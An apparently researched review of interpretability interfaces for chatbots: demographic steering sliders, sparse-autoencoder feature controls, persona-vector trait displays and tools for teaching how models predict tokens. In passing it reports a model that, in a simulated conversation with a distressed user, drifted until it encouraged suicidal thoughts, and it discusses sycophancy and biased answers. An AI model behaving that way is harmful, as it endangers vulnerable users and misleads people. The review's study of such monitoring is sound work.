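Chen and colleagues probably showed every participant the three interfaces in the same order. They report randomizing the tasks but don't mention randomizing the interfaces, and their procedure numbers the interfaces from the plain chat to the full version. If everyone finished with the full version, they rated it after more practice and with a good idea of what the researchers had built. Participants also filled out questionnaires only after the first and third interfaces, so we can't use the ratings to separate the effect of the controls from that of the display.

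The study did not test understanding objectively. Several participants said the chatbot had become more transparent to them, but people said similar things about the loan model in Chromik's study and then did poorly on a test. A suitable test would show people two new answers and ask which one the model wrote for a user it took to be a teenager. The study also did not independently measure whether the answers improved. The questionnaire asked participants whether they had received better suggestions after using the controls, but nobody judged the answers without knowing which settings had produced them.

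The biases that people found are worth following up, but each rests on one person's comparison of a few answers. A chatbot can plan a different trip each time it gets the same request, so confirming the Maldives result would take many itineraries at each setting. Steering may also exaggerate a bias. The control direction for low socioeconomic status comes from conversations in which a language model played a poorer person, so it may include that model's stereotypes. Without steering, the chatbot might not have cut two days from the trip of an ordinary user with little money.

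The study also had no group that corrected the chatbot in words, which is the baseline any internal edit has to beat. Typing "I'm a man, so no dresses, please" takes a few seconds. Five participants said unprompted that the controls were simpler than writing long prompts. Chen and colleagues add that an edit leaves no personal details in the chat history and doesn't have to be repeated when the model loses track of what the user wrote. These advantages are plausible, but the study didn't measure them.

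*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a chatbot with typing preferences to it. Its 14 participants asked for advice on gifts, travel, restaurants and recipes, using four interfaces in randomized order. One was a plain chat in which people could describe their preferences. The other three steered the model between two extremes, such as budget and luxury. One of these let people set the steering strength with a slider, another set it beforehand from their choices between pairs of answers, and the third adjusted it during the chat according to their reactions.

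The researchers measured how closely the preferences expressed in the answers matched those people had stated beforehand. The correlation was 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the choice between answers and 0.26 with automatic adjustment, compared with 0.11 for the plain chat. But none of the steering interfaces significantly increased satisfaction, perceived control or willingness to use the chatbot again. With 14 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The averages may also hide strong individual tastes, since six people rated the slider highest for future use, five automatic adjustment and three the choice between answers.

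This is the better evidence that steering can tailor answers to people, though it concerns their preferences rather than their demographics. The researchers scored the answers by their similarity to Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive businesses, which is a rough measure of answer quality. The plain chat was also a weak baseline in one respect, because people could leave out their preferences. A stricter comparison would have everyone type the same information that the slider conveys.

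### Do labeled controls work as labeled?

TalkTuner covers four attributes because each one needed its own set of labeled conversations, but a chatbot may also infer a user's religion, health or mood. Sparse autoencoders could provide many more controls without labeled conversations, since a designer could attach a slider to any automatically labeled feature that seemed relevant.

But these labels usually describe what a feature responds to, while a user who moves the slider cares about how changing the feature affects the model's output. Chen and colleagues found the same gap between reading and control probes, but these features often have no second direction trained for control.

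Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured the gap with 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they added a feature's direction **d** to the activation,

**x**′ = **x** + αm**d**

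where m is a scale for that feature, such as its highest activation, and α is the strength. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so a slider can't score well if the text is fluent and full of the right concept but doesn't address the user's question.

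The interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one would also steer better about 65 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. Steering with these features worked much better, but how well it worked was no longer related to interpretability.

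That analysis compares whole autoencoders, but a user deals with single features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared individual features in a very small language model. With a standard autoencoder, steering moved the text toward the labeled concept in only 6.3 percent of trials, and the quality of a label barely predicted success. Penalizing large weights during training raised the rate to 13.0 percent and made label quality a somewhat better predictor (a correlation of 0.14). The 13.0 percent rate excludes 115 of the 300 features, for which the researchers couldn't get a valid label.

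A label can also be accurate at one strength but not at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model labelled roughly "AI disclaimer", for phrases identifying the model as an AI. Turning it down reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as the label would suggest. The text remained as coherent as before, but every answer was now written as "we", up from 6 percent, which users would not expect from a slider marked "disclaimers".

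In a Qwen model, turning *up* a similar feature replaced some disclaimers with a musing, philosophical voice. But only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, so the change was partly a breakdown in the text. A check of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no others that coherently switched the model's voice, partly because steering usually damaged the text before it changed the voice. It isn't clear how common the problem is.

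Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that changing several features at once can ruin answers that survive each change alone, which matters for any dashboard with several controls. When they turned down three Qwen features together, some recipes and instructions for changing a tire became templates filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers. Turning down any one of the features by the same amount left such answers intact. Five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. TalkTuner lets people pin several attributes at once, and its designers acknowledge that they assumed the model represents each attribute independently.

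Newer results are more favorable to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features with the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On AxBench, the source of Wang and colleagues' steering score, features for several forums steered about as well as a reference method that trains a small set of additional weights. Autoencoders had done far worse in earlier tests on the same benchmark, and the choice of features and labels evidently explains much of the difference. But asking the model to include the topic still worked better than steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen describe as "controlled damage" to the model.

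Some controls also work well outside chat. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that raised the measured probability of laughter in generated speech from 1.5 to 79 percent, and others that changed the speaker's apparent gender and pace. Separate speech-analysis software confirmed the effects. The researchers had chosen the features using similar measurements, which is a sensible way to build a slider, but it means the results are weak evidence of how a typical feature behaves. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar representations improves steering.

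These results suggest that designers should base a control's label on tests of what it does, at every strength users can set and in combination with the other controls. For an attribute such as gender, a small set of well-tested probes is probably safer than thousands of automatically labeled features.

### What users make of automatically labeled sliders

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gave people automatically labeled sliders for revising text. The software generates 30 drafts for a request and finds up to three directions in which the drafts' activations vary most. A language model names each direction by comparing the drafts at its two ends. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were "vividness", "sensory" and "dissonance". Sixteen people revised drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions, and half started with each method.

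Participants found using the sliders much easier than typing requests. The median effort rating fell from 6 to 2 out of 7, and the average time per task fell from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes. Participants felt equally successful with both methods, but no independent judge compared the texts. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in writing.

Participants rated the labels as fairly accurate (median 5 out of 7). They were less convinced that each slider changed *only* what its label described (median 4.5, not reliably above the midpoint of the scale), so they seem to have noticed some side effects. Thirteen of them checked for these in a view that highlighted the differences between versions. TalkTuner could use such a view too, because a user who changes "gender" might otherwise miss that the new answer is also shorter.

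Neither Mallavarapu and Gu nor Bo and colleagues included a placebo slider that steered in a random direction. People might have rated the placebo's label as accurate too, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strong steering in random directions also changes what a model writes.

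## Showing chatbot users how the model's behavior shifts

TalkTuner shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them, but they may also need to know when the chatbot's behavior shifts. Someone who uses a chatbot for support every evening may not notice that it has gradually stopped disagreeing with them, because no single reply reveals the change.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found such drift in three open models. They had each model play hundreds of characters and computed the direction in its activations that separates its usual helpful manner from the average character. Other language models then played users and talked with each model for up to 15 turns. Its activations stayed near those of its usual manner in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with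 a simulated user in distress, one model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

A display of the model's internals might warn users about shifts in its behavior. In the main study of this idea, users could inspect the scores on the display but not edit them.

### From activations to a trait score

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tracked six traits in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), sophistication and roboticness. Each trait has two poles, such as empathetic and unempathetic.

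For each trait, the researchers had another language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One prompt for empathy asked for compassion and genuine care, and its opposite told the chatbot to treat the user's emotions as irrelevant. Under each prompt, Llama answered 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. A third model checked the 400 answers, and the researchers removed those that didn't show the intended trait.

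They then averaged the activations over each answer and over all answers of the same kind. If **m**₊ is the average for empathetic answers and **m**₋ the average for unempathetic ones, the direction for empathy is

**v** = **m**₊ − **m**₋

Researchers call such a direction a persona vector. Unlike TalkTuner's probes, it requires no training of a classifier. To score a conversation, the software takes the activation **a** at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model starts its reply, and computes

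s = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and that empathetic answers average (2, 3) and unempathetic ones (−1, −1). The difference between these averages is **v** = (3, 4), so ‖**v**‖² = 25. If the activation after a message is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/25 = 0.4. If the next message moves it to (1, −2), the score falls to (3 − 8)/25 = −0.2. The two averages are one point apart on this scale. The software then rescales the scores for display to run from −1 to 1, using extreme values from simulated conversations.

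To validate the scores, the researchers had a language model write 100 new system prompts per trait, each asking for that trait at a level from 1 to 10. The scores rose almost in a straight line with the requested level. R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight line explains, was at least 0.90 for every trait. Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average.

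This shows that the scores track the system prompt's instructions. It is weaker evidence that they track the chatbot's behavior, because the three people rated the instructions, not the replies. A separate simulation tested whether scores change during a conversation. With one of the study's system prompts, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the chatbot did not become much more sycophantic, or the score did not reflect the change.

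### A snapshot taken before the conversation

An earlier tool from the same group displayed similar scores only once. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested it with 80 people in *Neural Transparency*. Each participant wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the traits that their prompt was likely to produce in a smaller Llama model. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

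Participants' predictions differed systematically from the scores on 11 of the 15 trait poles that the researchers could analyze. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. Participants who saw the chart revised their prompts about as often as those who didn't, ended up with similar chatbots, and were just as confident that they could predict unintended behavior.

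The chart did increase trust, which averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without it (d = 0.46). People also rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98. These high ratings are a little worrying, because R² was only 0.34 for hallucination, the trait that concerns made-up information. Still, the chart may have usefully warned one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing it, and then got false information.

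### A chart that changes with every message

The 2026 version keeps the circular chart, in which longer segments mean stronger traits, but redraws it after every message. Below it, a history panel plots one trait over the whole conversation. Clicking an earlier turn restores that turn's chart and scrolls the chat to the message. After each turn, pulsing highlights and a "Behavioral Swing" notice mark the trait that changed most.

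Choosing a trait or a past turn is a form of selection. Users can also run a simple input test by writing something provocative and watching how the scores change on the updated chart.

Karny and colleagues tested the display with 246 people in two sessions. Nobody saw scores in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed snapshot based on the system prompt, and 80 to the updated display with its history panel and cues. Each person talked to a formal, obedient assistant in one session and a bold role-play character in the other, in varying order.

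In both sessions, participants read the chatbot's system prompt and rated the six traits from −10 to +10. They then chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again, based on what they had observed. The researchers divided the ratings by ten and computed each person's root-mean-square calibration error against the model's activation scores. For the primary outcome, they compared the ratings after the chat with the average activation score over the conversation.

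In the first session, errors were large, about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how the displays affected errors in the second session. A negative d means a smaller error.

| Participants' rating | Reference score | Any display compared with none | Updated display compared with snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the system prompt | d = −0.49 | Not significant |
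| After the chat | From the system prompt | d = −0.34 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Last turn | d = −0.35 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Average over the conversation | d = −0.36 | d = −0.32 (p = 0.037) |

On the primary outcome, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 percent of the time. The updating display's advantage over the snapshot was similar in size but much less certain. Its 95 percent interval is roughly −0.63 to −0.02, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. A replication could easily find a much smaller effect.

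Most of the benefit on the primary outcome came with the role-play character (p = 0.024 for the interaction between display and character). Karny and colleagues suggest that this character is harder to judge because its behavior varies more. That is plausible, but their simulations support it only weakly, since a message moved the scores by an average of 0.25 for the role-play character and 0.23 for the assistant.

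People without a display also rated their ability to predict the chatbot more highly than before, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), while people with a display showed no significant increase. The researchers think this suggests that displays reduce overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, which would require comparing the changes directly.

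The study provides less evidence about whether users notice a shift, which is what they need to do. Nobody asked participants whether or when the chatbot had changed. The closest measure is probably the comparison with the last turn, where the updated display had no significant advantage over the snapshot.

It is also unclear which part of the updated display helped, because the researchers tested redrawing, history and cues together. People with the updated display reported checking it more often than people with the snapshot (d = 0.68), perhaps because the cues kept drawing their attention. The cues mark the biggest change since the previous turn, however small, so they give no special warning of a gradual shift in one direction. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that cues based on longer trends might work better. An experiment that added the history panel and the cues one at a time would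 show whether updating the chart is enough on its own.

### Reading the chart or judging the chatbot

The main problem with these results is that accuracy was measured against the same activation score that the display shows. People who copied the chart's values would have looked well calibrated even if they had learned nothing about the chatbot.

This is clearest in the ratings before the chat. The chart next to the rating form showed the same scores that the researchers used as the reference. Someone who saw "empathetic" at 30 percent could enter +3 and be almost exactly right. The displays also reduced calibration error most in this comparison.

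Karny and colleagues reply that people rating a whole conversation have to combine what they saw over many turns, because the updated display never shows an average. This is a fair point, and one result supports it. If people had copied the final chart, the updated group should have matched the last turn's scores much better than the snapshot group, but the difference was not significant.

However, someone who watched the chart for ten minutes and ignored every chatbot reply could still estimate the average for each trait fairly well. The snapshot group saw only the starting scores, and the group without a display saw none, so the updated group had more information about the reference. Having to integrate the scores made the task harder than copying a number, but it does not show that people understood the chatbot better.

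The displays may mainly have taught people to give less extreme ratings. They brought ratings closer to the scores without helping people tell which way a trait leaned. In the first session, people chose the correct pole (for example, empathetic rather than unempathetic) about 52 percent of the time, close to chance, and in the second the displays made no significant difference to how often they did so (p = 0.67). A less extreme rating can be closer to the score even when it has the wrong sign. If a score is −0.2, changing a rating from +0.8 to +0.3 halves the error, but the rating is still on the wrong side of zero.

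### When the text and the score disagree

One participant gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating because its replies sounded kind, but its empathy score was −0.38. The study counts this as an error of 1.38 points on a scale from −1 to 1, though it isn't clear that the score was right.

The score may be useful because a model's words can be a poor guide to its behavior. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a language model toward forgiveness and had it play games about money. Another model rated the steered model's explanations as more forgiving, but steering made the model entrust less money to a partner who had previously betrayed it. Sycophancy could similarly go unnoticed if a chatbot gave a false but welcome answer in a neutral tone.

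Empathy in a chat is different because there is no separate action hidden behind the text. Most people would call a reply empathetic if it acknowledges the user's feelings and responds to them with care, whatever the model's activations were.

Evidence also suggests that one direction captures empathy poorly. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied three components of empathy in the same Llama model and two others: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation, and asking questions that invite them to say more. Steering Llama toward questions raised that component by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered acknowledgment by 0.23, so a single empathy score could miss opposite changes in its components. When the researchers told models to adopt different personas, the text's measured empathy changed substantially, but the three directions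 together accounted for only about 3 percent of the change in activations. They built their directions from different texts than Karny and colleagues did, so these results are indirect evidence about the display's scores.

A simpler reason to doubt the minus sign is that the formula does not ensure that zero falls halfway between empathetic and unempathetic answers. Suppose that in the earlier example the empathetic answers had averaged (0, −1) and the unempathetic ones (−3, −5). The direction **v** would still be (3, 4), but a typical empathetic answer would score −4/25 = −0.16. The validation could not have revealed this, because R² stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. A misplaced zero might also help explain why people chose the "correct" pole only about half the time.

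Changes in a trait's score between turns are safer to interpret than the score's sign, because any constant offset cancels out. This favors the history panel over the circular chart, which labels each trait differently depending on whether its score is above or below zero.

The same doubt applies to the finding that talking to the chatbot made people less accurate. In the first session, the average error against the system-prompt scores rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character. Comparing the later ratings with the average score over the conversation instead gave similar errors (0.64 and 0.69). Karny and colleagues conclude that conversation doesn't help people form an accurate picture. But people may have learned how the chatbot actually wrote and found that it didn't match the scores.

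For the participant who saw kindness in the replies, the text is probably better evidence than the score. A score of −0.38 would be a reason to reread the replies, but not enough reason to reject the participant's reading of them.

### What an independent reference would look like

An independent check of the displayed scores has to use the chatbot's behavior. Lu and colleagues checked their own measure this way. They gave a model 2,750 openings, most of which moved it away from its usual manner to some degree, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The activation score after the opening correlated moderately with the share of harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52). The model was about equally far from its usual manner when playing an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon. The score was therefore useful as a warning but couldn't identify the behavior on its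 own.

Any check also needs to account for the conversation's topic. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports that topic explained 53 to 64 percent of the variation in one model's trait scores when simulated users had no assigned personality. Text analysis and a separate language model provided evidence that shifts in the activations corresponded to visible changes in the replies. Even so, a user who switches from politics to creative writing might see the scores swing widely because the model has appropriately changed its tone.

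For empathy or romanticness, several people who had not seen the scores could rate the transcripts, and their average rating would serve as the reference. Sycophancy needs a behavioral test. Researchers could save a conversation at several points, continue each copy with a question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot agrees. They could then compare the participants' ratings and the displayed scores with these results.

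The display would have helped people judge the chatbot if those who saw it came closer to the independent reference than those who didn't. If they came closer only to the displayed scores, they would have learned just to read the chart. Karny and colleagues have made their code and data public. If these include the transcripts, other researchers could run the comparison for empathy without recruiting new participants to chat.

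A new experiment could add a placebo display that shows scores from someone else's conversation. If people relied on it, their judgments would move away from the independent reference, which would show how readily they trust a chart over the replies in front of them.

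## Letting beginners intervene inside a language model

A chat window shows only the finished reply, so it does little to teach people how a language model generates text. The model produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

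*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets beginners inspect this process and intervene in it. They can replace an activation partway through a run and see how the prediction changes, whereas Karny and colleagues' chart only let users read the scores. The tool requires no programming and works with the open models that researchers study, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

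### Reading each layer as words

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", this model predicts "Rome". PatchLens's first technique, the logit lens, shows roughly how such a prediction develops from layer to layer.

Normally the model converts only its last layer's activation into words. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, **W**, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "Rome", 2 for "Italy" and 0 for "the", the probabilities would be about 71, 26 and 4 percent. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. For example, if **h** is the activation at layer 20, the lens computes the scores **Wh** (a rescaling step is omitted here) and ranks the tokens by score.

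PatchLens does this for every layer and position and displays the results as a grid. Each row is a token of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell contains the top-ranked token. Clicking a cell shows a longer list. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 activation at "Tower", even though the words "city of" come later and can't affect that activation.

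The list shows which tokens would rank highest if the model's final step were applied to an intermediate layer's activation. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone from the list by layer 30, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. Like a linear probe, the lens also can't show that the model uses the information it reveals.

### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

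PatchLens's second technique, activation patching, does test whether the model uses the information:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save its activations. It predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the activation at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the one saved at "Tower".
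4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new prediction with "Rome".

A PatchLens user does this by dragging the "Tower" cell onto the "um" cell. The model then predicts "Paris", although the prompt still mentions the Colosseum. Typing "Eiffel Tower" into the prompt would also produce "Paris", but it wouldn't show where in the network the information was.

The patch shows that this one activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer to this prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch tests only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a city, so the patch can't show where the model handles English or the request for a city. To study those, a researcher could use an Italian version of the prompt as the source, or one that ends in "the country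 of".

The patch also doesn't prove that the model holds the information only at that spot. If either of two components can supply the answer, patching either one works. If the model needs both at once, patching one does nothing, so a failed patch doesn't show that an activation is irrelevant. The layer-20 activation also depends on all the earlier layers, and the patch doesn't show which of their steps mattered. Researchers therefore repeat the test across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time to keep the idea simple, so beginners get the weakest form of this evidence.

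### What philosophy students could do with the lens

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens through a programming notebook, first in a tutorial and then on questions of their own.

Of the ten students who finished, nine found signs of potentially interesting behavior. One gave the model a series of pairs, including "king: queen" and "actor: actress", that ended with "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This looks like a gender stereotype that later layers replaced, but the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from it, which would require testing many occupations and counting how often the stereotype appeared. Another student produced many variations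 of a prompt but then had too many graphs to read.

When the researchers asked what a better tool should offer, several students described a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed. This is why PatchLens includes patching. Students' confidence that they could explain how language models write rose for some and fell for others, mostly those who had been the most confident. The researchers think these students' confidence fell because they had learned how much they didn't know. That is plausible, but the workshop included no knowledge test that could confirm it.

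### What an interactive tutorial already achieves

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an established tool for people new to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The tool runs GPT-2, a small older model, in the browser and animates the flow of text through the model's components. Users can open a component to see its arithmetic, which is a form of selection, or type their own text, which is an input test.

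They can also change the temperature, a number T by which the software divides every score before converting the scores to probabilities. With T = 2, the 71, 26 and 4 percent in the example above become 55, 33 and 12 percent, so the model's choice is less predictable. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so changing it doesn't edit the network's activations.

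Cho and colleagues randomly assigned 90 beginners to use the tool, read a popular illustrated article or watch a popular video, with the article and video cut to cover the same topics. After up to 45 minutes of study, everyone took a seven-question quiz without access to the material. Tool users got 73.3 percent right, significantly more than the readers or the viewers (p = 0.021 for each comparison, one-sided). Viewers rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did, despite scoring lower.

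This is good evidence that the whole package teaches better than two popular alternatives, but the package also includes animation and a step-by-step guide. Another concern is that Cho and colleagues dropped 38 of the 128 people who started, some because they couldn't answer simple questions about their material or had spent five minutes or less on it. People who gave up on a dull or confusing resource would be missing from its results.

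### Sixty-one beginners and two interactive tools

Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to a guided tutorial in PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated their understanding. After exclusions, 61 participants remained.

| Outcome | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
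|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts beyond the tool's examples | 211 | 27 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower than Transformer Explainer users (95 percent interval −2.78 to 0.34). The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer taught more, but it doesn't show that the tools are equally good either. The minimum detectable effect was 2.20 questions, so the study would probably have missed a true difference of one question and could have missed a difference of two.

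The interval is more than three questions wide, so it can't rule out differences large enough to matter, but it does make a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question unlikely. The result is mildly disappointing for anyone who expected access to a model's internals to make a better general lesson.

The groups also differed from the start. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and may have studied harder. PatchLens users had seen more media coverage of AI and used AI tools somewhat more often. Adjusting for two unbalanced measures left the gap nearly unchanged, at 1.28 questions. Putting back the six people the researchers had removed, four of them for changing their answers until they passed the screening, had a larger effect, reducing the gap to 0.54. Every version of the analysis favored Transformer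 Explainer.

Participants took the quiz only after using a tool, so the study can't show that either tool taught them anything, although random assignment still makes the comparison between the tools fair on average. Both groups scored above the 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known many of the answers beforehand.

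PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they scored lower. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52). But the ratings did not reliably indicate which topics a person understood, and 15 people gave all nine topics the same rating.

The difference in mental demand was clearer (p = 0.009). Lower demand is good if the display was easier to understand, but not if people had less to think about, and it is unclear from the study which happened. In their written comments, 45 percent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 9 percent of PatchLens users. PatchLens users more often had trouble operating the interface (34 percent, compared with 10 percent). One spent a long time dragging cells and doubted that the patch had ever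 worked.

The largest difference was in how many people wrote their own prompts, but PatchLens's design encouraged this more. Its grid is empty until the user runs a prompt, and every lesson includes a suggestion to write one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine of its 29 users never ran anything else. Writing a new prompt also changes only the model's input, not its internals. Lincroft and colleagues counted prompts but don't report the number of successful patches, so it isn't clear how much people used patching, the feature that sets PatchLens apart.

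### Did the quiz test what patching teaches?

Lincroft and colleagues limited the quiz to things that either tool could teach. The questions covered, for example, how a chatbot produces four sentences, what text the model receives in a new conversation, and whether "I am 99% sure" is a real measure of confidence. A good article could teach all of this without mentioning activations. The quiz did not cover what a token at an intermediate layer means or what a successful patch proves.

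The wording of one question may also have put PatchLens users at a disadvantage. Three of its four answers, including the correct one, referred to the model's weights, a term that PatchLens's guided lessons don't use. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12.

The quiz therefore tested whether PatchLens is a better introduction to chatbots, not whether patching helps people understand how information inside a model affects its predictions. To test that understanding, researchers could show people two new prompts and have them say what the model would predict after a particular swap, or what they could conclude if the prediction stayed the same. Transformer Explainer users would probably do badly on this test simply because nobody had taught them about patching.

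Both tools were interactive, so the study compared different content and kinds of access rather than interaction with no interaction. To find out what patching itself adds, researchers would need one comparison group that watches recordings of other users' patches and another that can type prompts into the grid but not patch. Such experiments are rare. *From Attribution to Action*, which appeared earlier in 2026, identified only two studies that had measured how interventions of this general kind affect users, and one was a 12-person usability test.

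It is also uncertain whether understanding the mechanism changes how people use chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues cite one study in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations and made them ignore more of the right ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's answers.

### Why free exploration is not enough

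*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive articles about AI with 605 people. Each person was assigned one of four topics and either used an interactive article, read a PDF version of it, or got no lesson. In the article on language models, readers could change the words of a sentence and see what the model predicted for a blank. On this topic, average scores fell in all three conditions, to 66 percent with the interactive article, 68 percent with the PDF and 63 percent with no lesson. People's ratings of their own AI literacy still rose after both versions of the lesson.

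Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics, which included fairness and diversity, and that learners need more guidance with them. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the second test was harder. The first test asked about a model that summarized scientific papers, and the second about a lawyer who used a chatbot to draft a legal brief. A harder second test would lower scores even if nobody had become more confused, which is consistent with the drop among people who had no lesson. Both tests asked about risks and sensible uses, so neither tested whether people had learned from the article how a model fills in a blank.

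The combined results for all four topics are more informative. After adjusting for earlier scores, people who used the interactive articles scored about one point higher out of 100 than people who read the PDFs (p = 0.64). The standard error was 3 points, so an advantage of more than about 7 points is unlikely. Adding controls to an article evidently doesn't guarantee that people learn more from it.

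Guidance may matter more. *Meta-Analysis of Inquiry-Based Learning*, which combined 72 studies of learning through investigation, found that guidance improved learning activities by about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). This result covers what learners do during an activity rather than what they know afterwards, but it is relevant because the philosophy students had struggled with these same activities, such as designing an experiment and interpreting its results.

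The designers of both tools added guidance after early users had trouble using them. In a 145-person test of an earlier version of Transformer Explainer, 74 percent preferred it to an article, but some didn't know what to look at first. Cho and colleagues then added a 20-page guide that highlights the relevant part of the display, and participants in the later experiment rated it the most helpful feature. An early version of PatchLens averaged 51.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, where 68 is the usual benchmark, so Lincroft and colleagues moved the instructions into the tool. Neither team compared its finished tool with and without the guidance, so the evidence that guidance helps in these tools comes from users' opinions and from research in other subjects.

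A language model could provide some of the guidance. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web tool that analyzes a language model in three ways and has a second model explain each chart in plain language. In a study with 18 computer science undergraduates, novices answered 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly and the most experienced students answered 100 percent correctly. Experience did not correlate significantly with scores (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA helped novices keep up with more experienced students.

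That conclusion is premature. The questions were so easy that scores had little room to differ, and with 18 people the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Every participant had the written explanations, so there is no way to tell whether they helped. Participants often relied on the facilitator for context and asked for more built-in guidance, so the facilitator may deserve some of the credit. A beginner is also unlikely to notice an error in a generated explanation. Automated checks confirmed between 87 and 100 percent of the claims in ELIA's explanations, depending on the type of analysis.

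The prompts that PatchLens users wrote suggest that guidance also helps by giving people types of questions they can reuse. In one lesson, people claim to have told the model their favorite color earlier and let it fill in the color, which it can only guess because the prompt never names one. Three participants wrote their own versions, including one about a favorite pet. Twelve adapted the landmark prompts to other facts, such as the capital of Australia, and 14 invented arithmetic patterns like those in another lesson.

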